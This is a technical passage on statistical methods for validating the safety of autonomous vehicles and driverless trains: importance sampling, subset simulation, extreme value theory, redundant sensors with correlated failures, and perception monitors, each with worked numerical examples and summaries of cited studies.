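Suppose a vehicle crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in three successive frames, and each miss has a probability of 0.01, independently of the others. The crash probability is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. In importance sampling, the tester raises the miss probability in the simulator, say to 0.5, so that one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then gets a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

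(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶.

With 100 crashes in 800 runs, the estimate is 100 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ / 800 = 10⁻⁶, and its relative error is about 9%. Plain simulation needs 100 million runs for the same precision.

The weights correct only for the change the tester made. If the detector's real miss probability is 0.02, the real crash probability is 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is eight times too low no matter how many runs the tester adds. A failure missing from the model has probability zero in the model, and reweighting cannot change that. Such failures belong in the residual term of the safety argument.

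A tester can check the importance sampling calculation on a case where crashes are more common. With a miss probability of 0.1, the vehicle crashes on average once in 1,000 runs, so 100,000 ordinary simulation runs are enough to check the result. This exposes mistakes in the weights but not in the miss probability, which has to come from tests of the real detector.

### Simulating the detector's errors without images

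In that example, the tester set the miss probability directly and needed no images. A perception error model allows realistic drives to be simulated without images too. This statistical model takes facts about a scene, such as how far away a car is and how much of it is hidden, and gives the probability that the real detector would miss the car or misjudge its position. The simulator applies errors drawn from the model to the true object positions, then passes the result to the vehicle's planner in place of a detector's output.

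Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) argue in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that a simulation does not have to look real as long as the simulated detector fails in the same situations as the real one. Leaving out the images also cuts the computation needed for simulation by a factor of about ten. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on the KITTI recordings and noted which of 37,498 labelled objects it found. They then fitted a small neural network to these results to predict, from an object's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion, whether the detector would find it.

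They then simulated one car following another. The cars started 15 metres apart at 70 km/h, and the car in front later braked abruptly. The following car braked only if the detector reported an obstacle within 10 metres, and a gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash. A second network set the artificial miss rate according to the gap. In each of ten rounds, they simulated 100 drives and adjusted this network to make the most dangerous drives more likely. By the end, it left the detection rate almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it gradually where a miss could cause a crash.

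| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection at random half the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection at random half the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adapted miss rates | 100, after 1,000 to adapt | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second and third rows show that importance sampling can be badly misleading. Random detection produced many crashes, but they came from long series of misses that the modelled detector would almost never produce, so their weights were tiny. With 100 runs, the estimate had a standard error of only 18% but was more than 30 orders of magnitude below the one in the last row. Testers can catch this by adding runs and seeing whether the estimate changes sharply. Here, ten times as many runs raised it 18,000-fold. They can also check whether a few runs with large weights make up most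 of the total.

The last estimate has a standard error of 76%. Innes and Ramamoorthy repeated the adaptation with two other measures of how dangerous a drive was, and got 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The agreement is reassuring about the sampling, but nobody can confirm the figure by plain simulation, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not credible as a claim about a real car. The error model predicts detection only moderately well. Given one object that the detector found and one that it missed, the model gives the found one a higher probability of detection in 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the KITTI labels omit influences such as time of day, weather and reflections from the road. The simulation treats any variation the labels don't explain as random and independent in each frame, although an influence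 such as low sun lasts for the whole approach.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of frames on average, and a crash takes nine misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If one approach in 100 has low sun, in which the detector misses 90% of frames, the average can still be 2%, but the crash probability is about 4 × 10⁻³. An error model that matches the average exactly but omits the sun therefore underestimates the crash probability by a factor of about 8 trillion. This model also omits false alarms, so it gives zero probability to crashes caused by braking for something that isn't there.

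Developers can reduce the problem by adding more conditions to the model and by letting misses persist, as in the Markov chains of Piazzoni and colleagues. To test a model, they can simulate misses on recorded approaches that were not used for fitting, then compare the longest runs of misses with the real detector's. If the real detector loses one car in 500 for half a second and the simulated detector loses almost none, the crash estimate is useless, even if the average miss rates agree.

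### Using an error model to improve the detector

Corso and colleagues designed their aircraft detector using risk estimates from an error model. A missed detection matters most when there is just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft, and makes no difference once a collision is inevitable. Generating more training images of situations where a miss matters cut near collisions by 33% on its own, accounting for most of the 37% reduction in collision risk.

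The test consisted of 1,000 simulated encounters in which the aircraft flew in straight lines. In each, the two aircraft would have come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally if neither had manoeuvred. The test allows a fair comparison between detectors but doesn't give a collision rate per flight hour, because it doesn't include how often aircraft meet this way. Corso and colleagues trained the detector on simulated images, so the improvement may differ with a real camera. Their calculation assumes that an error depends only on the current situation, which rules out systems that filter detections over time. They do not claim a safety guarantee and recommend further testing before deployment.

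### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Importance sampling works for the behaviour of other road users as well as for perception errors. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, a tester can make simulated drivers do so once in ten and give each resulting crash a weight of 1/1,000. In dense traffic, it is hard to choose by hand what each vehicle should do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to train simulated traffic to produce dangerous events. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the same technique to adaptive test environments.

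*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) credits this line of work with showing that learned methods can actively expose failures. Developers can fix the failures found this way, but an assessor also needs to know how often they occur. To estimate that, the tester needs the weights, which depend on how often each manoeuvre occurs in real traffic. If the weights are based on one dangerous cut-in per 10,000 encounters but the intended routes have one per 2,000, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is five times too low. The tester can detect this error by switching off the test acceleration and comparing the simulated traffic with recordings from those routes, for example on how often vehicles cut in and how small the gaps are.

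Simulating dangerous traffic also reveals few perception failures if the simulator gives the vehicle perfect knowledge of its surroundings. The tester has to combine the traffic with a model of perception errors or with simulated sensor data.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Subset simulation estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. A probability of 10⁻⁶ is six successive steps of 0.1:

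1. Simulate 20,000 random approaches to a stopped car and rank them by the smallest gap between the two cars.
2. Keep the closest tenth. If these all came within 12 metres, one approach in ten gets that close.
3. Make small random changes to the 2,000 runs, for instance in speed or in the timing of misses. Discard any that no longer come within 12 metres, and choose among the rest in a way that preserves their real proportions, until there are 20,000 runs again.
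4. Keep the closest tenth of these, which may all have come within 8 metres, and continue until about a tenth of the runs end in a crash.

Six steps take 120,000 runs, or 75 days on the desktop computer, compared with 171 years for plain simulation. The errors multiply across steps, so if each estimated share is 20% too low, the final probability is 74% too low.

Subset simulation needs a measure of closeness to a crash that changes gradually as the crash approaches. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to a car with adaptive cruise control when another vehicle cuts in ahead. Results differed significantly between the several measures tested, though some gave precise and accurate estimates.

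The first step can miss a failure that doesn't develop gradually. Suppose late braking causes a crash in one approach in a million, and the detector also fails completely on one kind of lorry, which appears in one approach in 100,000. The first 20,000 runs have an 82% chance of containing no such lorry. If they contain none, and the small changes can't turn a car into a lorry, all later runs are variations on late braking. The estimate then stays near 10⁻⁶, although the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testers can guard against this by simulating each known type of object separately, but only if the simulator has a model of the lorry.

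### Learning the steps from data

An expert normally has to choose the measure of closeness to failure, which is difficult when the failure is a wrong answer about an image rather than a shrinking gap. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives the measure from examples. A neural network converts each input to a list of numbers, so that failures and correct results occupy different regions. A geometric score, such as the distance from the centre of the known failures, then ranks the inputs, and roughly the top tenth go on to the next step.

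Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by estimating how often small disturbances change a classifier's answer. Plain simulation, with a million disturbances per image, gave an average rate of 4.03 × 10⁻³. The five scores they selected gave rates between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³, while conventional subset simulation gave 9.6 × 10⁻³. The learned steps made the average error per image about 400 to 500 times smaller.

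This is a large improvement, but a rate of 4 in 1,000 is not rare. Plain simulation can estimate it to within 10% in about 25,000 runs. Wang and colleagues needed a rate this high to know the right answer, so the test does not show how accurate the method is at 10⁻⁶. The method also needs labelled failures to start from, and there may be none for a perception component's most dangerous errors. Their other application estimates how often users get language models to break safety rules, so neither application involves driving.

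They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This bound doesn't support a safety claim, which needs a limit on how far the true probability can exceed the estimate. If the learned score misses a region of failures, the estimate can be far too low and still satisfy the bound.

### Comparing simulated with real sensor data

Testers can also run the real detector in simulation, using images rendered by graphics software or generated from recordings by a trained model. They then don't have to list every condition that affects detection. But Innes and Ramamoorthy warn that a detector's failures on simulated images may not correspond to its failures on real ones. The same may be true of the artificial snow that Sahu and Carlan added to road signs.

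A detector can have the same average miss rate on simulated and real images but fail in different scenes. Suppose testers recreate 1,000 recorded scenes in the simulator, and the detector misses the car in 50 of the real images and 50 of the simulated ones. If 45 of the missed scenes are the same, the simulated images are difficult for the detector mostly in the same scenes as the real ones. An overlap of only three is about what chance would produce, and a search for dangerous scenes in this simulator would mainly find weaknesses that the detector does not have on the road. Methods that concentrate on failures make this worse, because they select inputs the detector handles badly, including those it handles badly because of flaws in the simulated images.

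The comparison covers only scenes that someone has recorded. To check the simulator as a whole, testers can use it to predict how often a more frequent event occurs, such as braking harder than 4 m/s², and compare the prediction with real driving. If the simulator predicts 20 such events in 10,000 km and the vehicle has 60, something in the simulated traffic, error model or vehicle dynamics is wrong. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, since it supports the estimated crash rate only if crashes have the same causes as hard braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* assessed the published ways of shortening road tests, found substantial gaps in all of them, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

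### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses in real driving can also help estimate how often crashes will happen. Engineers who design sea walls use extreme value theory to estimate the once-in-a-century water level from ten years of measurements. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) applies the same statistics to vehicles, replacing the water level with a threat measure. One such measure is the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking the vehicle can manage. At a value of 1, the vehicle must brake as hard as it can to avoid the collision.

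The analyst chooses a threshold u and keeps the highest value from each event that exceeds it. For a high enough threshold, these values approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(threat > x, given threat > u) = (1 + ξ × (x − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ are fitted parameters, and ξ determines how slowly the probability of extreme values falls off. For ξ = 0, the formula becomes an exponential. Multiplying the formula's value at x = 1 by the number of events above the threshold gives the expected number of collisions that braking could not prevent.

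Take an invented fleet that drives 250,000 km without a collision and records 500 events with a brake threat number above 0.5. With a scale of 0.05, the result depends on the shape as follows:

| Shape ξ | Share of events that reach 1 | One collision per |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | Never |
| −0.05 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 520 million km |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 million km |
| 0.05 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 million km |
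| 0.10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 million km |

With 500 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.045, so neighbouring rows fit the data almost equally well. If the best fit is ξ = 0, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence only that collisions are rarer than about one in 530,000 km, after allowing for the uncertainty in both parameters. The zero-failure rule gives one in 83,000 km from the same drive, so using the near misses strengthens the claim about sixfold, but only if the formula holds up to 1.

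Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, tested the method on 250,000 km of human driving. Their estimate for rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. But they could fit the distribution in two ways, and using only a few of the most extreme events made the drivers appear significantly safer than average. They attributed this to the drivers being trained test drivers, which is plausible, but statistics about average drivers cannot confirm it. An analyst should therefore fix the rule for choosing the threshold for extreme events before seeing the result, and report how the estimate changes with other thresholds.

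The choice of threat measure matters too. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that measures of how close a collision is to becoming unavoidable worked better than time to collision, the time until impact if nobody reacts. One reason is that the same time to collision can mean very different levels of danger. A vehicle 2 seconds from a stationary obstacle has to brake at 2.5 m/s² if it is travelling at 10 m/s, but at 7.5 m/s² at 30 m/s. Time to collision is still used, however. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the Pareto distribution to it for conflicts in simulated traffic and scales the result up to crashes per year, so errors in the simulated behaviour carry over into the extrapolation.

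### Why a missed object may leave no near miss

Extrapolation assumes that severe events are more extreme versions of mild ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as a smoothness assumption, meaning that the process must be regular enough for observed levels to indicate what happens at unobserved ones. A driver who often brakes slightly late and occasionally very late fits this description. Persistent misses usually don't, because a vehicle brakes gently if it detects a stopped car and not at all if it never detects it, with few cases in between.

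Suppose a detector misses one stopped car in a million for the whole approach. A test with 100,000 approaches has a 90% chance of including no such miss. If it includes none, all the recorded near misses come from approaches in which the detector worked. Extrapolating from them may give an estimate of one collision in a billion approaches, and the fit can look excellent even though the true rate is 1,000 times higher.

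Even when a persistent miss occurs during a test, the vehicle may not record it, because its log contains only the objects that its perception component reported. If the vehicle passes 30 centimetres from a pedestrian it never detected, the pedestrian will not appear in the log. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that researchers recently used the perception data of automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, so those estimates have the same limitation. In 2017, Åsljung left open how sensor errors affect the extrapolation, having tested it only on human drivers, who do not rely on the vehicle's sensors to see.

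In the 2022 thesis, Åsljung notes that verifying the rate of missed objects would require a dependable reference sensor or something similar. Testers could mount an additional lidar whose data the vehicle does not use, or have people label the recordings afterwards. If the reference sensor has the same weaknesses as the vehicle's own sensors, such as difficulty detecting black cars, both will miss the same objects, and those misses will still not appear in the log.

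With a good reference, testers can also count the unseen objects that the vehicle did not hit. If unseen pedestrians are spread evenly over a strip 10 metres wide and the vehicle is 2 metres wide, it passes about four of them for each one it hits. Counting all five cuts the length of the test to a fifth, but showing a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per encounter would still take 120 million encounters.

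## Using redundancy, monitors and operating limits when harmful cases are unavailable

If neither tests nor simulation can show that a detector misses few enough pedestrians, developers can make the system depend less on that detector. They can add a second detector or a monitor that warns when an output may be wrong, or they can keep the vehicle out of situations where a miss is likely or dangerous. Meeting the safety target then depends partly on each measure used, so each needs its own evidence.

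### What a second detector is worth

Suppose a vehicle has two detectors that each miss one object in 10,000, and it brakes if either reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss the same object is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Showing this joint miss rate directly takes 300 million encounters without a joint miss, while showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ for each detector takes only 30,000 without a miss.

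Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel miss too, such as dark clothing at night. These common-cause failures alone give a joint miss probability of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the figure for independent channels. If the developers eliminated the other 99% of the misses, the joint probability would hardly change.

The voting rule also matters. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on assuring the perception of automated vehicles, models a vote among several sensors whose errors are correlated. When errors are rare, their correlation is roughly the chance that one sensor errs when another does. The table shows the model's results for three sensors that each miss one in 10,000 objects and falsely report an object in one in 10,000 empty scenes.

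| Sensors that must report the object | Misses if independent | Misses at a correlation of 0.01 | False alarms at a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two of three | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All three | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Requiring only one sensor to report a detection gives the fewest misses but the most false alarms. A majority vote is a compromise, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the sensors' errors makes its misses a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent.

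### The case for testing subsystems separately

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses redundancy to reduce the test data needed for a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous sensing errors per hour. Collecting a billion hours of driving would take 3.3 million cars a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote. It assumes that the probability of two subsystems failing together is at most c times the product of their separate failure probabilities, where c = 1 if they are independent. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and the same for reporting one that isn't there, then

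P(dangerous error) ≤ 6 × c × p².

The 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems multiplied by two kinds of error. With c = 1, p may be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which testers can demonstrate with about 230,000 trials for each subsystem and kind of error. The paper therefore puts the number of examples needed on the order of 10⁵ instead of 10⁹.

The value of c is rarely constant. If a fixed 1% of errors share a cause, two subsystems fail together with a probability of about 0.01 × p, so c is about 0.01 / p and grows as the subsystems improve. Meeting the target then requires p to be below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which would take 180 million trials to demonstrate.

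The paper's argument for approximate independence is physical. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, cameras tend to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. This is a good reason to combine different sensors, but it doesn't establish a value for c. Fog also weakens lidar returns, so lidar can miss objects too, and both cameras and lidar have difficulty detecting a black car at night.

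### Why independence is hard to show

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examine how much correlation the argument can tolerate. For two subsystems with failure probability p and correlation ρ, the joint failure probability is approximately

ρ × p + p².

If two subsystems each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the p² term in the probability that both fail dominates only if ρ is smaller than p. By one estimate, direct evidence that perception is much safer than a human's would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between their failures would raise it to 37 billion.

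Proving that two channels' failures have a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To show that channel B misses at most one in 10,000 of the objects that channel A misses, testers need to observe 30,000 of A's misses and find that B shares none of them. Since A misses one object in 10,000, this takes 300 million encounters, the same number as a direct test of the joint miss rate. Showing only that B shares at most 1% of A's misses takes 3 million encounters and supports a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁶. Redundancy can therefore make a vehicle much safer, but its safety is not much easier to prove unless there are other grounds for believing that the channels fail independently.

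Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of simple neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small pictures of animals and vehicles, and measured the correlations between their errors.

| Training data | Correlation, letters | Correlation, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Different for each network | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Giving the networks different structures or starting weights hardly changed these figures. When the networks were trained on different data, each misread about 10% of the letters. By the formula for joint failures, both misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent.

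The two networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the letters they were most certain about, and least on those they were uncertain about. Wrong labels may explain part of this, because a mislabelled image counts as an error for both networks. But a vehicle that relies on agreement between two confident networks has little protection against these shared errors. Training the networks to make different errors made their errors less correlated but also made each network less accurate. Showing them different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still left the errors far from independent.

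These are toy tasks with high error rates, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The results still show that separate training by separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities. Morikawa and Matsubara distinguish this design diversity from functional diversity, where the channels use different kinds of input. A developer who wants credit for redundancy should use functional diversity and list the causes that could still make every channel fail.

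### Estimating error rates without labels

Comparing redundant sensors can also help estimate what fraction of objects each one detects. If sensor A reports 90% of the objects that sensor B reports, and their misses are independent, then A detects about 90% of all objects. This requires no labels, so an operator can apply it to recordings from a whole fleet.

Suppose a road has 10,000 objects and each of two sensors independently misses 10% of them. Each detects 9,000, including 8,100 that both detect. From these counts, an analyst correctly infers that each sensor misses 10% and that 100 objects were missed by both. Now add 200 black cars that neither sensor can see. The counts don't change, so the analyst still estimates a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 2.9% (300 of 10,200 objects).

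The error is worse at low miss rates. If each sensor misses one object in 10,000 and 1% of these misses are common to both, the method estimates each sensor's miss rate only 1% too low. But it estimates a joint miss rate of about 10⁻⁸ when the true rate is 10⁻⁶, which understates the danger to the vehicle a hundredfold.

Estimating false alarms as well takes at least three sensors if the recordings all come from one kind of traffic. Three yes-or-no reports can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. All seven are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, which are how often an object is present and each sensor's miss rate and false-alarm rate, so none are left for checking whether the errors are independent. Five sensors give 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns, so the analyst can include some correlations and test the model. But an object that every sensor misses produces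 the same reports as an empty road, however many sensors there are.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) traces methods for estimating reliability without ground truth to medicine, where Hui and Walter estimated the accuracy of diagnostic tests in 1980 without knowing which patients were ill. *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) developed a Bayesian version for vehicles and tried it on simulated data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on real recordings from an area that five sensors covered. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as those based on a high-resolution lidar and human labels, but did not match them exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field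 Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) got close estimates from Waymo's driving data with some settings, but other settings changed the results.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can help detect that one sensor has become worse, but it can't show that a vehicle meets its safety target, particularly when the main danger is an object that none of the sensors detects.

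### A monitor that warns of possible errors

Morikawa and Matsubara describe the usual arrangement in functional safety, where a monitor stops a component or replaces its output when something goes wrong. If the monitor is sufficiently independent of the learned component, developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related and build the monitor to the full integrity level. This is hard for perception, because a monitor that reliably detected every missed pedestrian would itself be a reliable pedestrian detector. Most perception monitors only estimate how much to trust an output, for instance from how blurred the image is.

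Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, calculate how much such a monitor contributes. In their example, a component decides from an image whether there is a stop sign. A dangerous failure is a missed sign without a warning, and its probability must be at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. They build up the calculation in steps:

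1. Test the component on 100,000 images of stop signs. With no other evidence, it passes if it misses fewer than 149.
2. Estimate how often the vehicle will leave the component's intended scope, public roads in Germany. They assume 0.0005 and count every output outside the scope as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything else.
3. Measure how many misses the monitor catches. In the example it catches 85 out of 200, which supports a claim of at least 30%.
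4. Add a check of the GPS position. If half of the out-of-scope cases are trips abroad and the check catches 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases.

The probability of a failure without a warning is then at most

m × (1 − s − w) + s × (1 − g),

where m is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, s the out-of-scope share, w the share of misses that the monitor catches, and g the share of out-of-scope cases that the GPS check catches. Setting this equal to 0.002 gives the highest acceptable m:

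| Evidence included | Highest acceptable m | If 0.1% of the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The monitor and the GPS check together let the component miss more signs than testing alone would allow. Wrong labels more than cancel this gain, because Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a missed sign.

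The last two figures in the right-hand column are too high. They depend on the monitor catching 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels, but the monitor was tested only on misses that the labels revealed. It may well also fail on images that confused the labeller. If the monitor catches none of the hidden misses, the limits drop to 0.0007 and 0.0011.

A component with the 200 misses in the example would also fail, because the upper bound on its miss rate at 99.99% confidence is 0.0026, slightly above the 0.0025 in the last row. But bounding the miss rate and the monitor's success separately wastes evidence. Testers can directly count the misses that had no warning. There are 115, which gives an upper bound of 0.0016. Adding 0.00025 for undetected out-of-scope use gives about 0.0019, so the component meets the target if the labels are right. The developers must finalize the monitor's settings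 before this test, or they could adjust them until the count was low enough.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false warnings

The GPS check can get numerical credit because Germany's borders are known. Developers can also use a novelty detector, which compares each input with the test data and warns if they differ too much. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors but give them no credit in the calculation. Developers can measure how often the detector warns unnecessarily, because they have a representative sample of inputs from inside the scope. But they can't say what share of unfamiliar inputs it would catch without a representative sample of everything outside the scope, since catching 99% of pictures of cats, for example, doesn't show that it would catch an overturned lorry.

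The monitor's 30% figure has a related weakness, because it is an average over the misses in the test. If the monitor catches many misses in blurred images but none caused by stickers on signs, the perception component can miss a stickered sign in image after image without any warning. Testers should therefore count unwarned misses per sign as well as per image.

Kläs and colleagues' formula doesn't include false warnings. A monitor that warned on every image would reduce the probability of an unwarned failure to zero, but the vehicle would make no progress. Suppose the monitor in the example also warns on 1% of the images in which the component finds the sign correctly. In 100,000 images it would give 85 justified warnings and 998 false ones, so 92% of its warnings would be false. At ten frames a second, warnings on 1% of frames would be 360 an hour.

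Whether this is tolerable depends on what the vehicle does after a warning. Kläs and colleagues list switching to a less capable but proven algorithm, slowing down, asking the driver to take over, and manoeuvring the vehicle into a safe state as possible responses. Slowing slightly for half a second does little harm, but hard braking can injure someone in the car behind. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 injures somebody and the developers have allotted 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour to this cause, the vehicle may make only one such stop in 10,000 hours. A monitor's requirement should therefore limit both unwarned failures and false warnings, with a stricter limit on false warnings if the response is more drastic.

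### Limits on speed, weather and place

Slower driving gives the detector more time to detect an obstacle. A hypothetical vehicle can detect obstacles from 60 metres at ten frames a second, needs half a second to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². Its detector misses one in 10,000 obstacles in every frame. It has an independent 50% chance of missing each of the others in any given frame, and a single detection is enough to start braking.

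| Speed | Frames before braking must start | Obstacles detected too late |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 5 | 3.1 × 10⁻² |
| 54 km/h | 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 36 km/h | 45 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Slowing from 72 to 54 km/h cuts late detections by a factor of about 300. Slowing further to 36 km/h prevents almost no additional failures, because nearly all the remaining ones are persistent misses. The lower speed still makes a collision less severe, since the vehicle has 44% as much kinetic energy as at 54 km/h.

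Limits on weather and place reduce exposure to harmful conditions. If fog makes up 1% of driving hours and the crash rate in fog is 50 times the rate in clear weather, fog accounts for about a third of crashes. Excluding fog removes those crashes only if the vehicle detects it and can stop safely when it forms during a trip. If the vehicle fails to detect one foggy hour in ten, its crash rate stays about 5% above the clear-weather rate. Limits on place are easier to enforce because the vehicle can compare its position with a map. Developers can't set a limit for a condition they haven't thought of.

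A vehicle can also adjust its speed to what its sensors can currently detect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* says that sensors affected by heavy fog should signal that high speeds would be dangerous, so the vehicle slows down. The lower speed also makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous, although a car behind may still be driving fast.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

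Trains hit obstacles so rarely that developers can't collect enough real cases to train or test a detector. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate whether redundancy could make up for this on unstaffed freight trains running on open lines at up to 120 km/h. They set this speed limit because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains. They allow the system to report a clear track when there is an obstacle at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This is the SIL 3 limit, which they justify partly by the small number of people a freight train endangers.

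The design has three modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. Every channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and it signals a fault if the two disagree for long. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so an obstacle goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

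Gleirscher and colleagues used a probabilistic model of the channels and voters, but the result is close to simple multiplication. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One module misses | 0.04² | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| All three modules miss | (1.6 × 10⁻³)³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Undetected obstacles per hour | 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

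That is almost 300 times lower than the limit. They give a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but their own figures work out to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Both rates are far above the limit, so they need three modules.

The result depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. At two obstacles a day, the limit allows all six to miss the same obstacle 1.2 times in a million. A common cause would use up this allowance if it accounted for only one in 33,000 of a single channel's misses. If 1% of the misses were common to all six, the train would miss 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ obstacles an hour, over 300 times the limit. Testing the six channels together would take 2.5 million obstacles, or about 3,400 years for one train.

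Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test instead. For each test image, software identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a standard test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are not, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. But two good channels should both rely on pixels from the obstacle, so their pixels may be related even if their errors are not. Two channels that use different pixels can also both miss a grey rock on grey ballast. A test that finds no dependence in a few thousand images cannot rule out a common cause behind one miss in 33,000.

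Weather is the common cause of failure they treat explicitly. They expect at least one channel to recognise when fog, snow or a sandstorm has blinded all the cameras at once, because the images then show no shapes or only noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. This works in dense fog, but in thin fog the nearby track may look normal while an obstacle 500 metres away is invisible.

They also propose a way to find kinds of obstacle that a channel has never recognised. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups, then keep drawing test images until they would expect to have seen any remaining kind. But this requires a large, varied database of obstacles on tracks, which they assume is available. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind that accounts for 1.2 in every million obstacles, testers would need to draw 2.5 million images.

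The model leaves out false alarms because it covers only moments when there is an obstacle or a degraded image. If each of the six channels raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the train would stop unnecessarily about once a week.

Gleirscher and colleagues note that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. They would therefore base certification on ANSI/UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, which allows for the residual errors of learned components.

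The safe.trAIn project's objective, a 1% probability of failure on demand, is much easier to meet. A single module with independent channels would miss 0.16% of obstacles, well within the objective. It would still meet the objective with a correlation of up to 0.22 between its channels, by the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues. At a correlation of 0.58, as in the letter experiment, it would miss 2.4% and fail. A test with a few hundred obstacles could settle whether the module meets the objective, because joint misses would be common enough to count.

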